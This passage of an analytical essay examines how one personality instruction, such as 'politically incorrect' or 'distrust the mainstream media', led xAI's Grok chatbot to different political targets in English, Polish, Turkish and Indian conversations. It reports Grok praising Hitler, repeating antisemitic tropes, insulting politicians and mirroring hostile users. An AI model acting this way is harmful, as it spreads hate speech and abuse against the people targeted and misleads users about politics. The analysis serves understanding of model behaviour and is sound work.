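# Why one personality instruction gives an AI model different politics in different languages

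## Why words like "contrarian" need a reference point

Grok is a chatbot that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, runs on the social network X, where it answers users in public. Musk had promised users in both India and Poland an edgy, unfiltered, "anti-woke" chatbot. In March 2025 Grok's answers in India rated the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as more honest than Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who leads a party of the nationalist right. Grok became a favourite of that party's critics, according to the BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India*. In July 2025 its posts in Polish called Prime Minister Donald Tusk, a pro-European centrist whom the nationalist right opposes, a traitor and an "EU puppetmaster", as the news site Notes from Poland reported.

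The two episodes are not a controlled comparison, because xAI changed Grok's instructions between them and the Polish posts did not all favour one side. The Polish Press Agency's report *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* also mentions offensive answers about Tusk's main adversary, Jarosław Kaczyński, and about Pope John Paul II. Still, the contrast shows a problem for any developer who gives a chatbot a personality and releases it worldwide. A disposition instruction gives a model a general trait, such as scepticism or irreverence, without specifying which political positions follow. The model has to derive political content from that trait, meaning the positions it takes and the people or groups it attacks or defends, and this content may differ between languages.

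### How a model acquires a trait

The quickest way to give a model a trait is through the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message in every conversation. Changing it requires no new training. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a May 2025 report by The Verge, describes a prompt that told Grok it was "extremely skeptical" and did not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media. In July xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so long as it could substantiate them, and another telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* includes both lines, neither of which names a party, a politician or a country.

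A developer can also train the trait into the model. Anthropic does this with Constitutional AI, and OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, but neither company has disclosed its full procedure for shaping character. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open version. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas; the humorous one includes a willingness to tease users gently. A teacher model answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and a smaller model answered the same prompts without it. Training then pushed the smaller model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. Finally, the smaller model wrote 10,000 self-descriptions and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it further on that text. This last step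 is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution doesn't mention.

The trained personas held up better against prompts designed to break them than personas set by a system prompt or by steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations. Training also made different models' trait preferences more alike. Maiya and colleagues measured how strongly three models preferred each of about 150 one-word traits, and the average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards.

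The researchers say that this kind of character training changes manner more than content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of one model all declined, each in its own style. Manner and content are harder to separate in political traits. A model can be poetic about any policy, but to be contrarian it has to disagree with somebody. If the constitution doesn't specify whom, the model will fill in that detail along with the others the constitution leaves out.

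Developers normally write one such text for everybody. xAI, which now publishes its code under the name SpaceXAI, describes its public collection of prompts by product, with one chat assistant and one bot on X. The programmer Simon Willison sorted Anthropic's published system prompts, which go back to July 2024, into files by model (Willison, 2026). Neither description mentions a division by language or country.

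There are practical reasons to use one English system prompt for every language. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats a single prompt that works well in every language as the goal. The researchers built 1,000 system prompts from a set of components and tested them on three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with questions on academic knowledge, mathematics and moral judgment in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. English system prompts did slightly worse than translated ones on all four measures, including cross-lingual consistency, the share of questions that get equivalent answers in every language. The researchers judged the loss marginal and noted that a single English prompt saves effort.

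Zhang and colleagues' results are less reassuring for personality than for mathematics. Prompt components that set a role, style or behaviour were associated with lower accuracy and consistency, sometimes because the model put the style ahead of the question. They also concede in a footnote that some questions may naturally have different answers in different languages because norms differ. A model that solves the same equation differently in French and Hindi has made at least one mistake, but if it answers "Is the prime minister honest?" differently, the two users may simply have been asking about different people.

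### Words with a gap in them

"Contrarian" requires a consensus to oppose, "politically incorrect" requires a taboo to break, "irreverent" requires something that other people revere, and "sceptical of the mainstream media" requires a mainstream. Each term has a stable dictionary meaning, but that meaning doesn't specify which consensus, authority or taboo the trait is measured against. That missing element is the trait's reference point. "Concise" needs little or no reference point, because a short answer is short in both Warsaw and Delhi.

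Some survey evidence suggests that what is taboo varies by country. Norris (2023), in *Cancel Culture*, used answers from almost 2,500 political scientists in more than 100 countries to test who feels silenced at work. In rich societies with mostly liberal cultures, such as the United States, Sweden and Britain, scholars on the right were the most likely to perceive a worsening climate. In societies with more traditional moral cultures, such as Nigeria, scholars on the left were. The evidence for traditional societies is thinner. Nigeria was the only developing country with more than 70 respondents, according to Times Higher Education's *Cancel culture*, though Norris found a similar leaning towards self-censorship on the left when she pooled all 78 developing countries. The survey also records what academics perceive rather than what a whole society forbids. Still, the results fit the ordinary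 idea that what a person can't comfortably say depends on what the people around them believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between two kinds of meaning, character and content, in words such as "I" and "here". A word's character is its linguistic rule, which is the same for every speaker. The rule for "here" is that it refers to the location of the context. A word's content is what it refers to on a given occasion, so the content of "here" is Warsaw for one speaker and Delhi for another. Ambiguous words such as "bank" are different because they have a short, fixed list of meanings, and a good translator can choose among them. A perfect translation of "here" keeps the same rule, so the word still refers to a different place in each context. If "politically incorrect" works the same way, even a very careful translation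 of a system prompt will not stop its political content from shifting.

The comparison with indexicals is only approximate. "Contrarian" is not on Kaplan's list, and it is closer to "local", "neighbor" and "enemy", which describe a relation to something that speakers often leave unstated. An enemy, for example, is always somebody's enemy. Philosophers disagree about whether such words are indexicals. Some hold that their content shifts with context. Others hold that each word always expresses the same relation between two things, and that the context or an unspoken element supplies the second thing. One proposed test counts against the indexical reading. If Smith says "I am hungry", Jones cannot truthfully report this as "Smith said that I am hungry". But if Smith says "George is a contrarian", Jones can report it in the same words, wherever Jones lives. The dispute matters little to a developer,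 because on all of these views something besides the word itself determines what the speaker conveys.

The philosopher John Perry separates automatic indexicals such as "I" and "tomorrow", whose reference follows from public facts about the utterance, from discretionary ones such as "this man", whose reference depends on what the speaker intends. "Politically incorrect" is closer to the second kind. A developer in California, a user in Kraków and the people who wrote the model's training text may each have a different taboo in mind, and the phrase doesn't specify which one is meant, so it can easily pick out the wrong one. So only experiments, not the meaning of the words alone, can show whether a model will re-anchor a trait, that is, apply the same disposition instruction against a different reference point in each language or national debate.

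### Two precedents from political science

Political scientists have long argued over labels like this. Huntington (1957), in *Conservatism as an Ideology*, compared three definitions of conservatism. The first ties it to the aristocratic reaction against the French Revolution. The second treats it as a set of universal values, such as order, balance and moderation. Huntington defended the third, the situational definition, which treats conservatism as the arguments people use to defend established institutions of any kind when something fundamentally threatens them. On this definition, conservatism is not permanently allied with or opposed to any particular ideology. Huntington adds, in a passage quoted in Schliesser (2023), *Huntington, the woke, and Radicalization*, that it may even be necessary for defending liberal institutions. His main example was Edmund Burke, who defended established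 societies in India and America as well as in England.

Two of Huntington's remarks apply to chatbots. In a footnote, he describes an American in Europe who praises the United States as the land of freedom and equality until somebody asks about the position of Black people in the South. The American then talks about gradual change and habits that no law can alter overnight. The arguments change because a different institution is under attack, even though the speaker and the language are the same. Huntington also recognized that his definition of conservatism fails in sheer chaos or permanent revolution, when a conservative has nothing to defend. In quieter times, conservatives may instead lack real opponents, and he accused the "New Conservatives" of his own day of inventing threats out of abstract "isms" for this reason. Schliesser thinks "woke" now serves as such a threat. A model told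 to be contrarian in a debate without a clear consensus is in a similar position, and may construct a consensus to oppose.

Populists define themselves by whom they oppose. In *The Populist Zeitgeist*, Mudde (2004) defined populism as an ideology that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's general will. He called it "thin-centred" because it has few concepts of its own and combines easily with other ideologies, including communism, ecologism, nationalism and socialism. Jörg Haider's Freedom Party in Austria was a populist party of the radical right, while the Dutch Socialist Party combined populist arguments with democratic socialism. Opponents within one country and language can also make the same appeal. In Mudde's British example, the Countryside Alliance accused the Labour government of being an alien elite that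 threatened the way of life of the real English people, while Labour presented itself as the champion of the same people against a privileged upper class. A model told to "side with the people against the elite" could therefore join either camp, and the user's choice of English would not indicate which one.

Unlike Huntington's account, Mudde's gives a thin ideology a core that stays the same wherever the ideology appears. In this case, the core is a moral division of society that rules out compromise. A chatbot's trait may also have a core. The sneering tone and the suspicion of official statements could stay the same across languages while the target changes.

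A language model may treat "politically incorrect" as a fixed list of views, much like the definition of conservatism that Huntington rejected. It may have learned from its training text, mostly from American arguments, to associate the phrase with a particular set of opinions. The instruction would then produce those opinions in Polish and Hindi too, without re-anchoring to local politics. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. If so, a fixed association is at least as plausible as the model correctly interpreting the phrase relative to its context.

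### One instruction in two countries

People in two imaginary countries, each with its own language, use an AI model instructed to "distrust the mainstream media". The large newspapers and broadcasters favour the government in the first country and oppose it in the second. A user in each country asks the model, in the local language, whether the government has managed the economy well.

Suppose the model takes "mainstream" to mean a country's large outlets. In the first country, these outlets praise the government's record. The model discounts the praise, which gives complaints on small opposition websites relatively more weight, and its answer turns against the government. In the second country, the large outlets report mostly on the government's failures. The model discounts those reports, which gives the government's own figures more weight, and its answer turns in the government's favour.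 The model interpreted the instruction the same way both times, but a reader comparing the answers would think one came from an opposition supporter and the other from a government loyalist.

A sceptic who discounts a media report has less evidence to go on and may end up undecided, whereas a contrarian asserts the opposite of what the report says. Telling a model to be contrarian about media reports should therefore make its answers differ more between the two countries than telling it to be sceptical of them.

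The word "mainstream" also leaves open which outlets it refers to. Government supporters in the first country may use it mainly for the foreign press, which criticises their government. A model that had learned the word from them would discount the foreign critics and defend the government, the reverse of the result above. A model with a fixed American reference point would distrust the large American outlets in both conversations. Since these outlets publish little about either economy, the instruction would barely change the answers.

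### Four things that can change with the language

At least four things can vary with the language, so a difference between the two answers does not prove that the reference point has moved. Finding out which of them caused the difference takes more than one pair of answers.

A model's default stance is the position it takes on an issue when it has been assigned no trait or identity. An experimenter can find it by deleting the instruction and asking again. If the model already criticises the first government and praises the second without being told to distrust the media, the difference comes from what it learned in each language, not from the trait. Nikhil Pahwa, who edits the Indian technology policy site MediaNama, gave the BBC a similar explanation, arguing that Grok reproduces the tone of the X posts it was trained on.

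To detect a moved reference point, the experimenter measures how the instruction changes each answer from the default stance in the same language. If the instruction makes the answer harsher on the government in the first country and kinder in the second, a difference in default stance cannot explain the opposite shifts. A further check separates the effect of the prompting language (the language of the request) from that of the national debate (one country's parties, media, disputes and taboos). The experimenter asks both questions in English and names the country. If the shifts still point in opposite directions, the model's reference point comes from the country; if they disappear, it came from the language. Languages that several countries share allow the same check in reverse.

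Trait strength is how strongly the trait shows, whatever its political content. It resembles the scale in an adjective like "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses how a person can be tall for a philosopher and short for a basketball player. "Extremely skeptical" likewise has both a target and a degree. If only strength varies, the instruction should move answers in the same direction in both languages, but further in one. The gap should also appear on nonpolitical subjects, such as a film or a diet. A difference in strength is easy to mistake for a change of reference point. Where the trait has no effect, the answer returns to the default stance, so a model that is rebellious in one language and bland in another can look as though it has changed sides.

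Mirroring occurs when a model adopts the tone or opinion of the user or thread it is answering. An experimenter can detect it by changing only how the user asks, while keeping the language, country and instruction the same. In the Polish episode, Grok called Tusk a traitor in reply to provocative prompts but described the label as a right-wing media narrative under a neutral prompt, according to the broadcaster Polskie Radio. If xAI did not change the system prompt between those answers, the difference came from the user's wording.

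xAI itself pointed to mirroring as part of what went wrong in July. Its statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, blames three lines of the prompt. One told Grok to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect that in its response. According to xAI, the lines led the chatbot to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread. A chatbot with such an instruction will sound like the opposition wherever the opposition asks most of the questions, whether or not the word "mainstream" has found a local meaning.

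## Grok in July 2025 in English, Polish and Turkish

In early July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in English, called Poland's prime minister a traitor in Polish, and insulted Turkey's president and the founder of its republic in Turkish. xAI mentioned no separate instructions for these languages in its explanation, so the episode is a natural test of how one personality instruction affects a model's answers in three national debates. The test is rough because two sets of instructions were active that week, and outsiders could read only one at the time.

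### The published lines and the blamed lines

On 21 June, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use in training Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists some of the replies, which falsely claimed that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. These replies suggest that people took the phrase as a request for particular claims, several of them familiar from American arguments. It is unclear whether any of them reached the model that answered users in July.

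On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and over the weekend the company changed Grok's public system prompt on GitHub. *Musk pulls hateful X posts after AI chatbot lauds Hitler* (Polskie Radio, 2025) reports that, besides the lines on biased media and "politically incorrect" claims, the new prompt told Grok to "deeply research and form your own conclusions before answering partisan arguments". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, who dates the change to Monday 7 July and considers the new prompt more aggressive than the old one. The May prompt warned Grok against blind deference but still allowed it to check a newspaper's view and agree, while the July prompt's assumption that the media were biased gave it a reason to disagree from the start.

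A second change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI described it in an apology late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update to code that feeds into the chatbot had brought back old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. To find the instructions responsible, xAI ran ablations, in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the fault disappears.

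xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok to reflect the "tone, context and language" of a post, another described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the third asked for engaging replies written "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines made Grok ignore its core values in some cases to engage the user, and reinforce leanings in a thread, including hate speech.

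The published line on political correctness permits only claims that Grok can substantiate. The blamed line on the same subject is about people rather than claims and sets no standard of evidence, so a model can follow it just by being rude to somebody.

### What Grok posted

The best-known English posts came after a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children killed in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in far-left activism, and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited "to deal with ...", Grok named Hitler. Asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps, according to Czopek. Newsday reports that Grok also repeated the trope that Jews run Hollywood and defended itself by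 arguing that labelling truths as hate speech "stifles discussion".

Grok's more ordinary political replies in English were mixed. One user reported an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. But according to Polskie Radio, Grok also claimed that budget cuts backed by Musk had made the Texas floods worse.

Tusk's candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, lost Poland's presidential election on 1 June to Karol Nawrocki, whom the national-conservative opposition party Law and Justice (PiS) supported, and Tusk backed calls for recounts. Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk's Grok chatbot* (2025) links some of Grok's abuse of Tusk to that dispute. One post, which drew more than 880,000 views before it was deleted, called Tusk a traitor who "sold Poland to Germany and the EU". Another accused him,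 in cruder terms, of years of servility towards Angela Merkel and Brussels. Notes from Poland points out that PiS regularly makes both accusations.

The OECD's *Grok AI Update Causes Offensive and Harmful Outputs on X Platform* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects Polish headlines that show further targets. Grok insulted Roman Giertych, a member of parliament on Tusk's side, as well as Musk, X and itself. It praised the far-right politician Grzegorz Braun and Konfederacja, an alliance to the right of PiS, and Krzysztof Bosak, one of the alliance's leaders, responded with "welcome aboard". Grok also insulted Mateusz Morawiecki, a former PiS prime minister, in answers to questions about him, calling him a "smartass in a suit" who had got rich on EU funds along with his party.

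In Turkish, Grok posted vulgarities about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother, and offensive replies about Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the modern republic. According to Newsday, a pro-government news channel reported that users' questions had prompted the posts about Erdoğan. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe* also reports that Grok mocked religion and answered Turkish prompts with posts that readers took as glorifying Hitler. The targets come from different political camps, since Erdoğan draws much of his support from religious conservatives, while Atatürk is above all a hero to secular Turks. Turkish law protects Erdoğan, Atatürk and Islam alike, with up to four years in prison for insulting state figures or religious beliefs.

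### How Turkey and Poland responded

The Ankara prosecutor opened an investigation and asked for restrictions under Turkey's internet law, citing a threat to public order. On 9 July a criminal court in Ankara ordered a block on some of Grok's content, the first official censorship of the chatbot anywhere, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts. Newsday describes the order as a ban on the whole platform, but this seems to be a mistake, since Global Voices found Grok still accessible in Turkey after the ruling. The transport and infrastructure minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, confirmed that there was no full ban but said wider restrictions were possible.

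Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister responsible for digital affairs, announced on 9 July that the government would report Grok to the European Commission. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," he told a radio station, in remarks carried by Reuters. He was also willing to consider blocking X in Poland. The same day he wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to request an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*.

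The Commission summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting on 15 July (Swindle, 2025, *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*). In January 2026 it ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data on Grok. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission president criticises X over spread of deepfakes*, the Commission was responding to a wave of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot, not to the posts about Tusk or Hitler.

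### Which posts fell within the 16 hours

xAI gave 16 hours as the time for which the faulty code was live. In local time, the period looks like this:

| Place | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| California | 11 p.m., 7 July | 3 p.m., 8 July |
| US East Coast | 2 a.m., 8 July | 6 p.m., 8 July |
| Poland | 8 a.m., 8 July | midnight, 8 July |
| Turkey | 9 a.m., 8 July | 1 a.m., 9 July |

The Steinberg and Hitler posts in English date from 8 July. Grok described its earlier posts as an error at around 6 p.m. Eastern time, close to the end of the period, so these posts very probably fall within it.

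PAP and Notes from Poland also date the Polish posts to 8 July. Only posts that Grok wrote between midnight and 8 a.m. that day would fall outside the period in question, and few Poles would have been asking it about Tusk at those hours. The Polish press also reacted quickly, with eight articles dated 8 July on the OECD list. The dating is weaker for Turkey because Global Voices and the Stockholm Center for Freedom give the date of the court order but not of the posts. The Turkish posts are probably from 8 July too, but no one has shown this.

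Other reports place some of the antisemitic replies too early for xAI's account. Heise's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* describes increasingly antisemitic content from Monday 7 July onwards, and in Germany that Monday ended eight hours before the faulty code went live. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) is dated 6 July. Agence Europe writes that the antisemitic posts came to light at the weekend. If any of these dates is right, some of the behaviour began under the published prompt alone, and the deprecated lines made an existing problem worse. But the evidence is weak, because Heise gives no time for any particular post, and journalists writing on 9 July could easily have confused the weekend of the update with the day of the posts.

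### Doubts about xAI's explanation

Outsiders could not check the instructions that xAI blamed. In May, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI promised to publish its system prompts. But Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending politically correct people does not appear in the history of those published prompts. He argued that xAI should publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live, because publishing by hand had failed.

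The ablations also leave open whether the deleted lines caused the fault on their own. If the fault disappears when engineers delete a line, that line was necessary, given the model and the rest of the prompt, but other parts of the prompt may have been necessary too. The published "politically incorrect" line was presumably part of the same prompt, and the apology that Engadget quotes gives no result for removing it. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, suspected that line. He told Czopek that if you turn up the dial for "politically incorrect", you get a flood of politically incorrect posts. xAI evidently disagreed. On 15 July it went back to a prompt that permitted politically incorrect claims, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

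Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That explanation puts much of the responsibility on users, and it covers only part of what happened. Engadget notes that Grok sometimes made Nazi references nobody had asked for, which compliance can't explain.

### Local taboos, the user or the thread

A neutral question helps to separate re-anchoring from mirroring, because Grok should still have attacked the local consensus if it had re-anchored, but not if it was mirroring. A third possibility is exposure to the thread, in which Grok picks up claims and phrases from the other posts it reads. A neutral question under hostile posts could then still get a hostile answer.

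The Polish answers fit mirroring best. Grok called Tusk a "traitor", but under a neutral prompt it attributed that charge to right-wing media and found hypocrisy on both sides, according to Polskie Radio. When asked about PiS politicians, it insulted Morawiecki and Kaczyński. The "traitor" insult alone could also have come from a chatbot set on defying Poland's pro-European establishment, but the other answers fit that explanation less well.

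Some users also asked for the abuse more or less directly. The most prominent post about a 1980s crisis in Tusk's marriage was a reply to a user who had asked for the story in the style of a gangster film, as Notes from Poland reported. Its obscenities are weak evidence of what Grok treated as a Polish taboo, because the user had chosen the genre.

The contrast between provocative and neutral prompts is limited evidence because it comes from a few quoted answers, without the full wording or time of each question. The published prompt told Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased. Grok may have given the neutral answer because it applied this instruction to Poland's right-wing media, which would be a kind of re-anchoring that xAI probably didn't intend. Or it may have returned to its default stance on Tusk.

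The content of the abuse is some evidence for re-anchoring, because a fixed set of American opinions would not include the claim that Tusk had sold his country to Germany. But any hostile answer about Tusk has to draw on Polish politics, whatever made it hostile. The praise for Braun and Konfederacja is stronger evidence, because it goes beyond insulting whomever the user disliked. But without the questions that produced it, nobody can tell whether users had asked Grok to pick a favourite.

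Grok told Marcel Kiełtyka of the Polish fact-checking association Demagog that Musk's Friday update had made it "more 'based' and right-wing", according to PAP. This explanation should carry little weight, because language models cannot reliably identify the causes of their own behaviour, and Grok had access to posts on X about the update, which it may have been repeating.

Mirroring and re-anchoring may also have worked together. The instruction to offend politically correct people didn't specify who they were, but Grok was also told to reflect the context of the post, so it could identify them from that. For a PiS supporter's post, they would be Tusk and his allies, and for a post by somebody who despises PiS and the Church, they might be admirers of John Paul II. The reference point would then have moved from thread to thread within one language, and Polish and English answers would differ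 on average mainly because different people were asking about different politicians.

The Turkish posts are weaker evidence of re-anchoring to a national taboo than they first appear. Grok insulted figures and beliefs that Turkish law protects, on both sides of the country's main political divide. But the authorities were looking for illegal insults, so the roughly 50 posts they identified would show broken taboos even if Grok had insulted everyone in Turkey equally. Users had also chosen at least some of the subjects. Grok reportedly glorified Hitler in Turkish, and because similar content appeared in other languages, this is evidence against re-anchoring.

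Exposure to other posts explains more of the English material. "Every damn time" was already a stock phrase among antisemites online, and Grok used it the same way. A later fault in Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, shows how such material can reach an answer without a hostile user. According to an xAI statement that Willison quotes, the model had no surname to give when asked for one, so it searched the internet and came back with the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Such exposure, or an association learned in training, could also explain the Nazi references that no user had requested. Exposure explains the Polish contrast less well, unless the neutral question happened to come in a friendlier thread.

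### The New York Times audit

Reporters at The New York Times tested Grok's instructions without giving it a thread to copy. They asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through its API, the interface that programmers use. According to The Decoder, they ran each set of questions with one of xAI's past system prompts. Because the questions stayed the same, the reporters could trace a change in the answers to the prompt.

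With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, which contained the "politically incorrect" line, it answered that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. The test included no angry user, so mirroring can't explain the change.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder makes the weaker claim that Grok still leaned left on social topics. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent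 "corrections"* reports that the gap between subjects grew over the period.

However, these totals don't measure the effect of the line permitting "politically incorrect" claims, which xAI had withdrawn after the Hitler posts and did not restore until 15 July. The first update after the withdrawal shifted answers clearly to the left. The 11 July prompt then told Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly. So the rightward movement on 11 July came from these instructions, neither of which names a political side. On American questions, distrust of the mainstream media apparently moved Grok to the right on taxes and government but not on abortion. If Grok had learned to treat "distrust the media" as "be a conservative", it should have moved right on abortion too.

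Musk's complaints may have partly set the direction of Grok's politics. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts how Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. A developer who corrects individual answers this way gives a model a reference point unrelated to the user's country.

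The Times also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This comparison provides the default stance needed to test a trait, but only for American questions. The audit probably also lacked the three blamed lines, if the reporters worked from xAI's published prompts, so it can't show what those lines did in Polish or Turkish.

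### Two datasets of Grok's replies

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) have since built the larger of two bulk collections of Grok's public replies. *@GROKSET* contains 182,707 threads, with about 1.1 million posts, from March to early October 2025. The researchers ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for insults, obscenity and similar categories, and it flagged 366 of them, or 0.09 per cent. Three annotators then read all 366 to find out what had led to them.

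Grok's toxic replies were rarely unprompted, and they mostly followed two patterns. In one, the user asked Grok to play a character. For example, a user had it translate a condolence message about floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added curse words, much like the Polish gangster film example. In the other, Grok copied the user's tone. One user swore at it while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and Grok swore back while correctly explaining that heat changes the proteins in muscle.

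That reply copied the user's manner but did not change the facts. The Polish posts went further if they adopted users' opinions of Tusk as well as their vocabulary. Migliarini and colleagues did not measure how often Grok adopts users' opinions, but they reprint a conversation about Turkey that suggests how it might happen. A user asked why Musk was helping the Turkish government silence the opposition, and Grok answered that he wasn't directly supporting the government. Two questions later, it conceded that X's compliance with Turkish law suited Erdoğan's "censorship goals". Grok may have been giving in to the user, or just adding detail to a consistent view.

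The dataset is a poor record of the July incident. Detoxify flagged no "identity attacks" in seven months of replies, although on 8 July Grok had publicly attacked people for having Jewish surnames. The most likely reason is that xAI had deleted the posts before the researchers could collect them, a bias that Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge. They also collected about half as many conversations per six-hour block in July as in most other months. Detoxify's multilingual version covers Turkish but not Polish, and the researchers do not report toxicity rates by language.

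The other dataset ends before the incident. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025. English accounted for 48.9 per cent of the prompts, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic. The researchers classified prompts by purpose, topic and language but did not test whether Grok took the questioner's side.

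Two of their figures still bear on the July posts. Users made 79.8 per cent of their requests inside existing threads, so Grok could have been exposed to other people's posts in most conversations. The median reply had 44 views, while the post that called Tusk a traitor had more than 880,000. Newspapers and ministers saw the replies that users had found worth spreading, and a bland answer to a neutral question about Tusk was unlikely to be among them.

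The larger dataset, which records a language for every post, allows a fairer comparison. Researchers could sort questions about politicians into hostile, neutral and friendly, then check how closely the replies match the attitude of the questions in each language. They could do this for most of 2025, but many of the relevant posts from 8 July are gone.

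## Grok in India, France and Britain

Between March 2025 and March 2026 Grok also drew official complaints in India, France and Britain. In India it was irreverent about the government, in France about the history of the Holocaust, and in Britain about people who had died in football disasters. What users asked for varied a great deal between cases, so the difference in targets is informative only after allowing for that.

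xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts only in May 2025, after the Indian posts, so outsiders can't know exactly what instructions Grok had when it wrote them. Press reports on the French and British posts don't identify the prompt in use either. The three cases therefore can't show what any particular line of a prompt did, but they show what Grok attacked when people in different countries pushed it.

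### Modi or Gandhi

The Indian episode began when a user called Toka asked Grok to list their "10 best mutuals", meaning accounts on X that follow each other. When Grok was slow to answer, Toka swore at it, and it replied with the list and some misogynistic insults in Hindi. According to the BBC, Grok's later reply that it had been having fun but "lost control" drew two million views, and other users began provoking it too.

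*Unfiltered with Grok* (Kapoor, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW, traces the chatbot's political reputation to a satirical account that asked it who was honest, Narendra Modi or Rahul Gandhi. Grok did not answer at first, and other users called it a coward. Five minutes after the question, it named Gandhi, citing public perception and "less baggage on transparency issues", and added that it was not afraid of anyone. The first user had asked Grok to compare the two men and name one, and other users had dared it to answer, but Grok chose which man to name and gave the reasons.

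Some users asked much more leading questions. The Wire, an Indian news site, quotes one who asked which politicians and media channels Grok would jail for spreading communal hatred (hatred between religious communities). After another user swore at Grok for staying silent, it answered in Hindi that, according to research, Modi and three other politicians from his party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), were to blame. It also named three news channels. The question assumed that somebody deserved jail, so a neutral reply was very unlikely.

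But Grok also criticised Modi when the question did not call for it. When a user asked how many press conferences Modi had held since taking office, Grok gave the number and added that his record showed that he preferred interviews to open questions. That comment is hard to explain as mirroring the user, although other posts in the thread may have influenced Grok.

Joyojeet Pal, who studies the political use of social media at the University of Michigan, told the BBC that the most dominant voices on X lean right and dismiss liberal arguments, but that the larger body of data behind Grok is probably more balanced and often contradicts them. This seems to conflict with Nikhil Pahwa's view that Grok was reproducing the discourse on X, because copying the loudest accounts should have made Grok prefer Modi. Both may be partly right if Grok's swearing came from X and its politics from the wider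 training text.

### Contradicting the government or repeating its critics

Grok's answers looked rebellious in India because people there are afraid to say some things themselves, as Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation told Kapoor. But an opinion that is daring in one country can be ordinary in the foreign press. Grok may have been defying an Indian consensus or repeating views of the Modi government that are common in published reporting.

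DW's own conversation with Grok mostly supports the second explanation. Kapoor's team asked it political questions and told it to be brief, accurate and unfiltered. Grok wrote that India's democracy was under threat, citing the country's Reporters Without Borders press freedom rank of 159th and the label "electoral autocracy" from the democracy researchers at V-Dem. Kapoor noted that most answers drew on media reports and posts on X. Someone who had read the same reports could have reached the same conclusion without wanting to be contrary.

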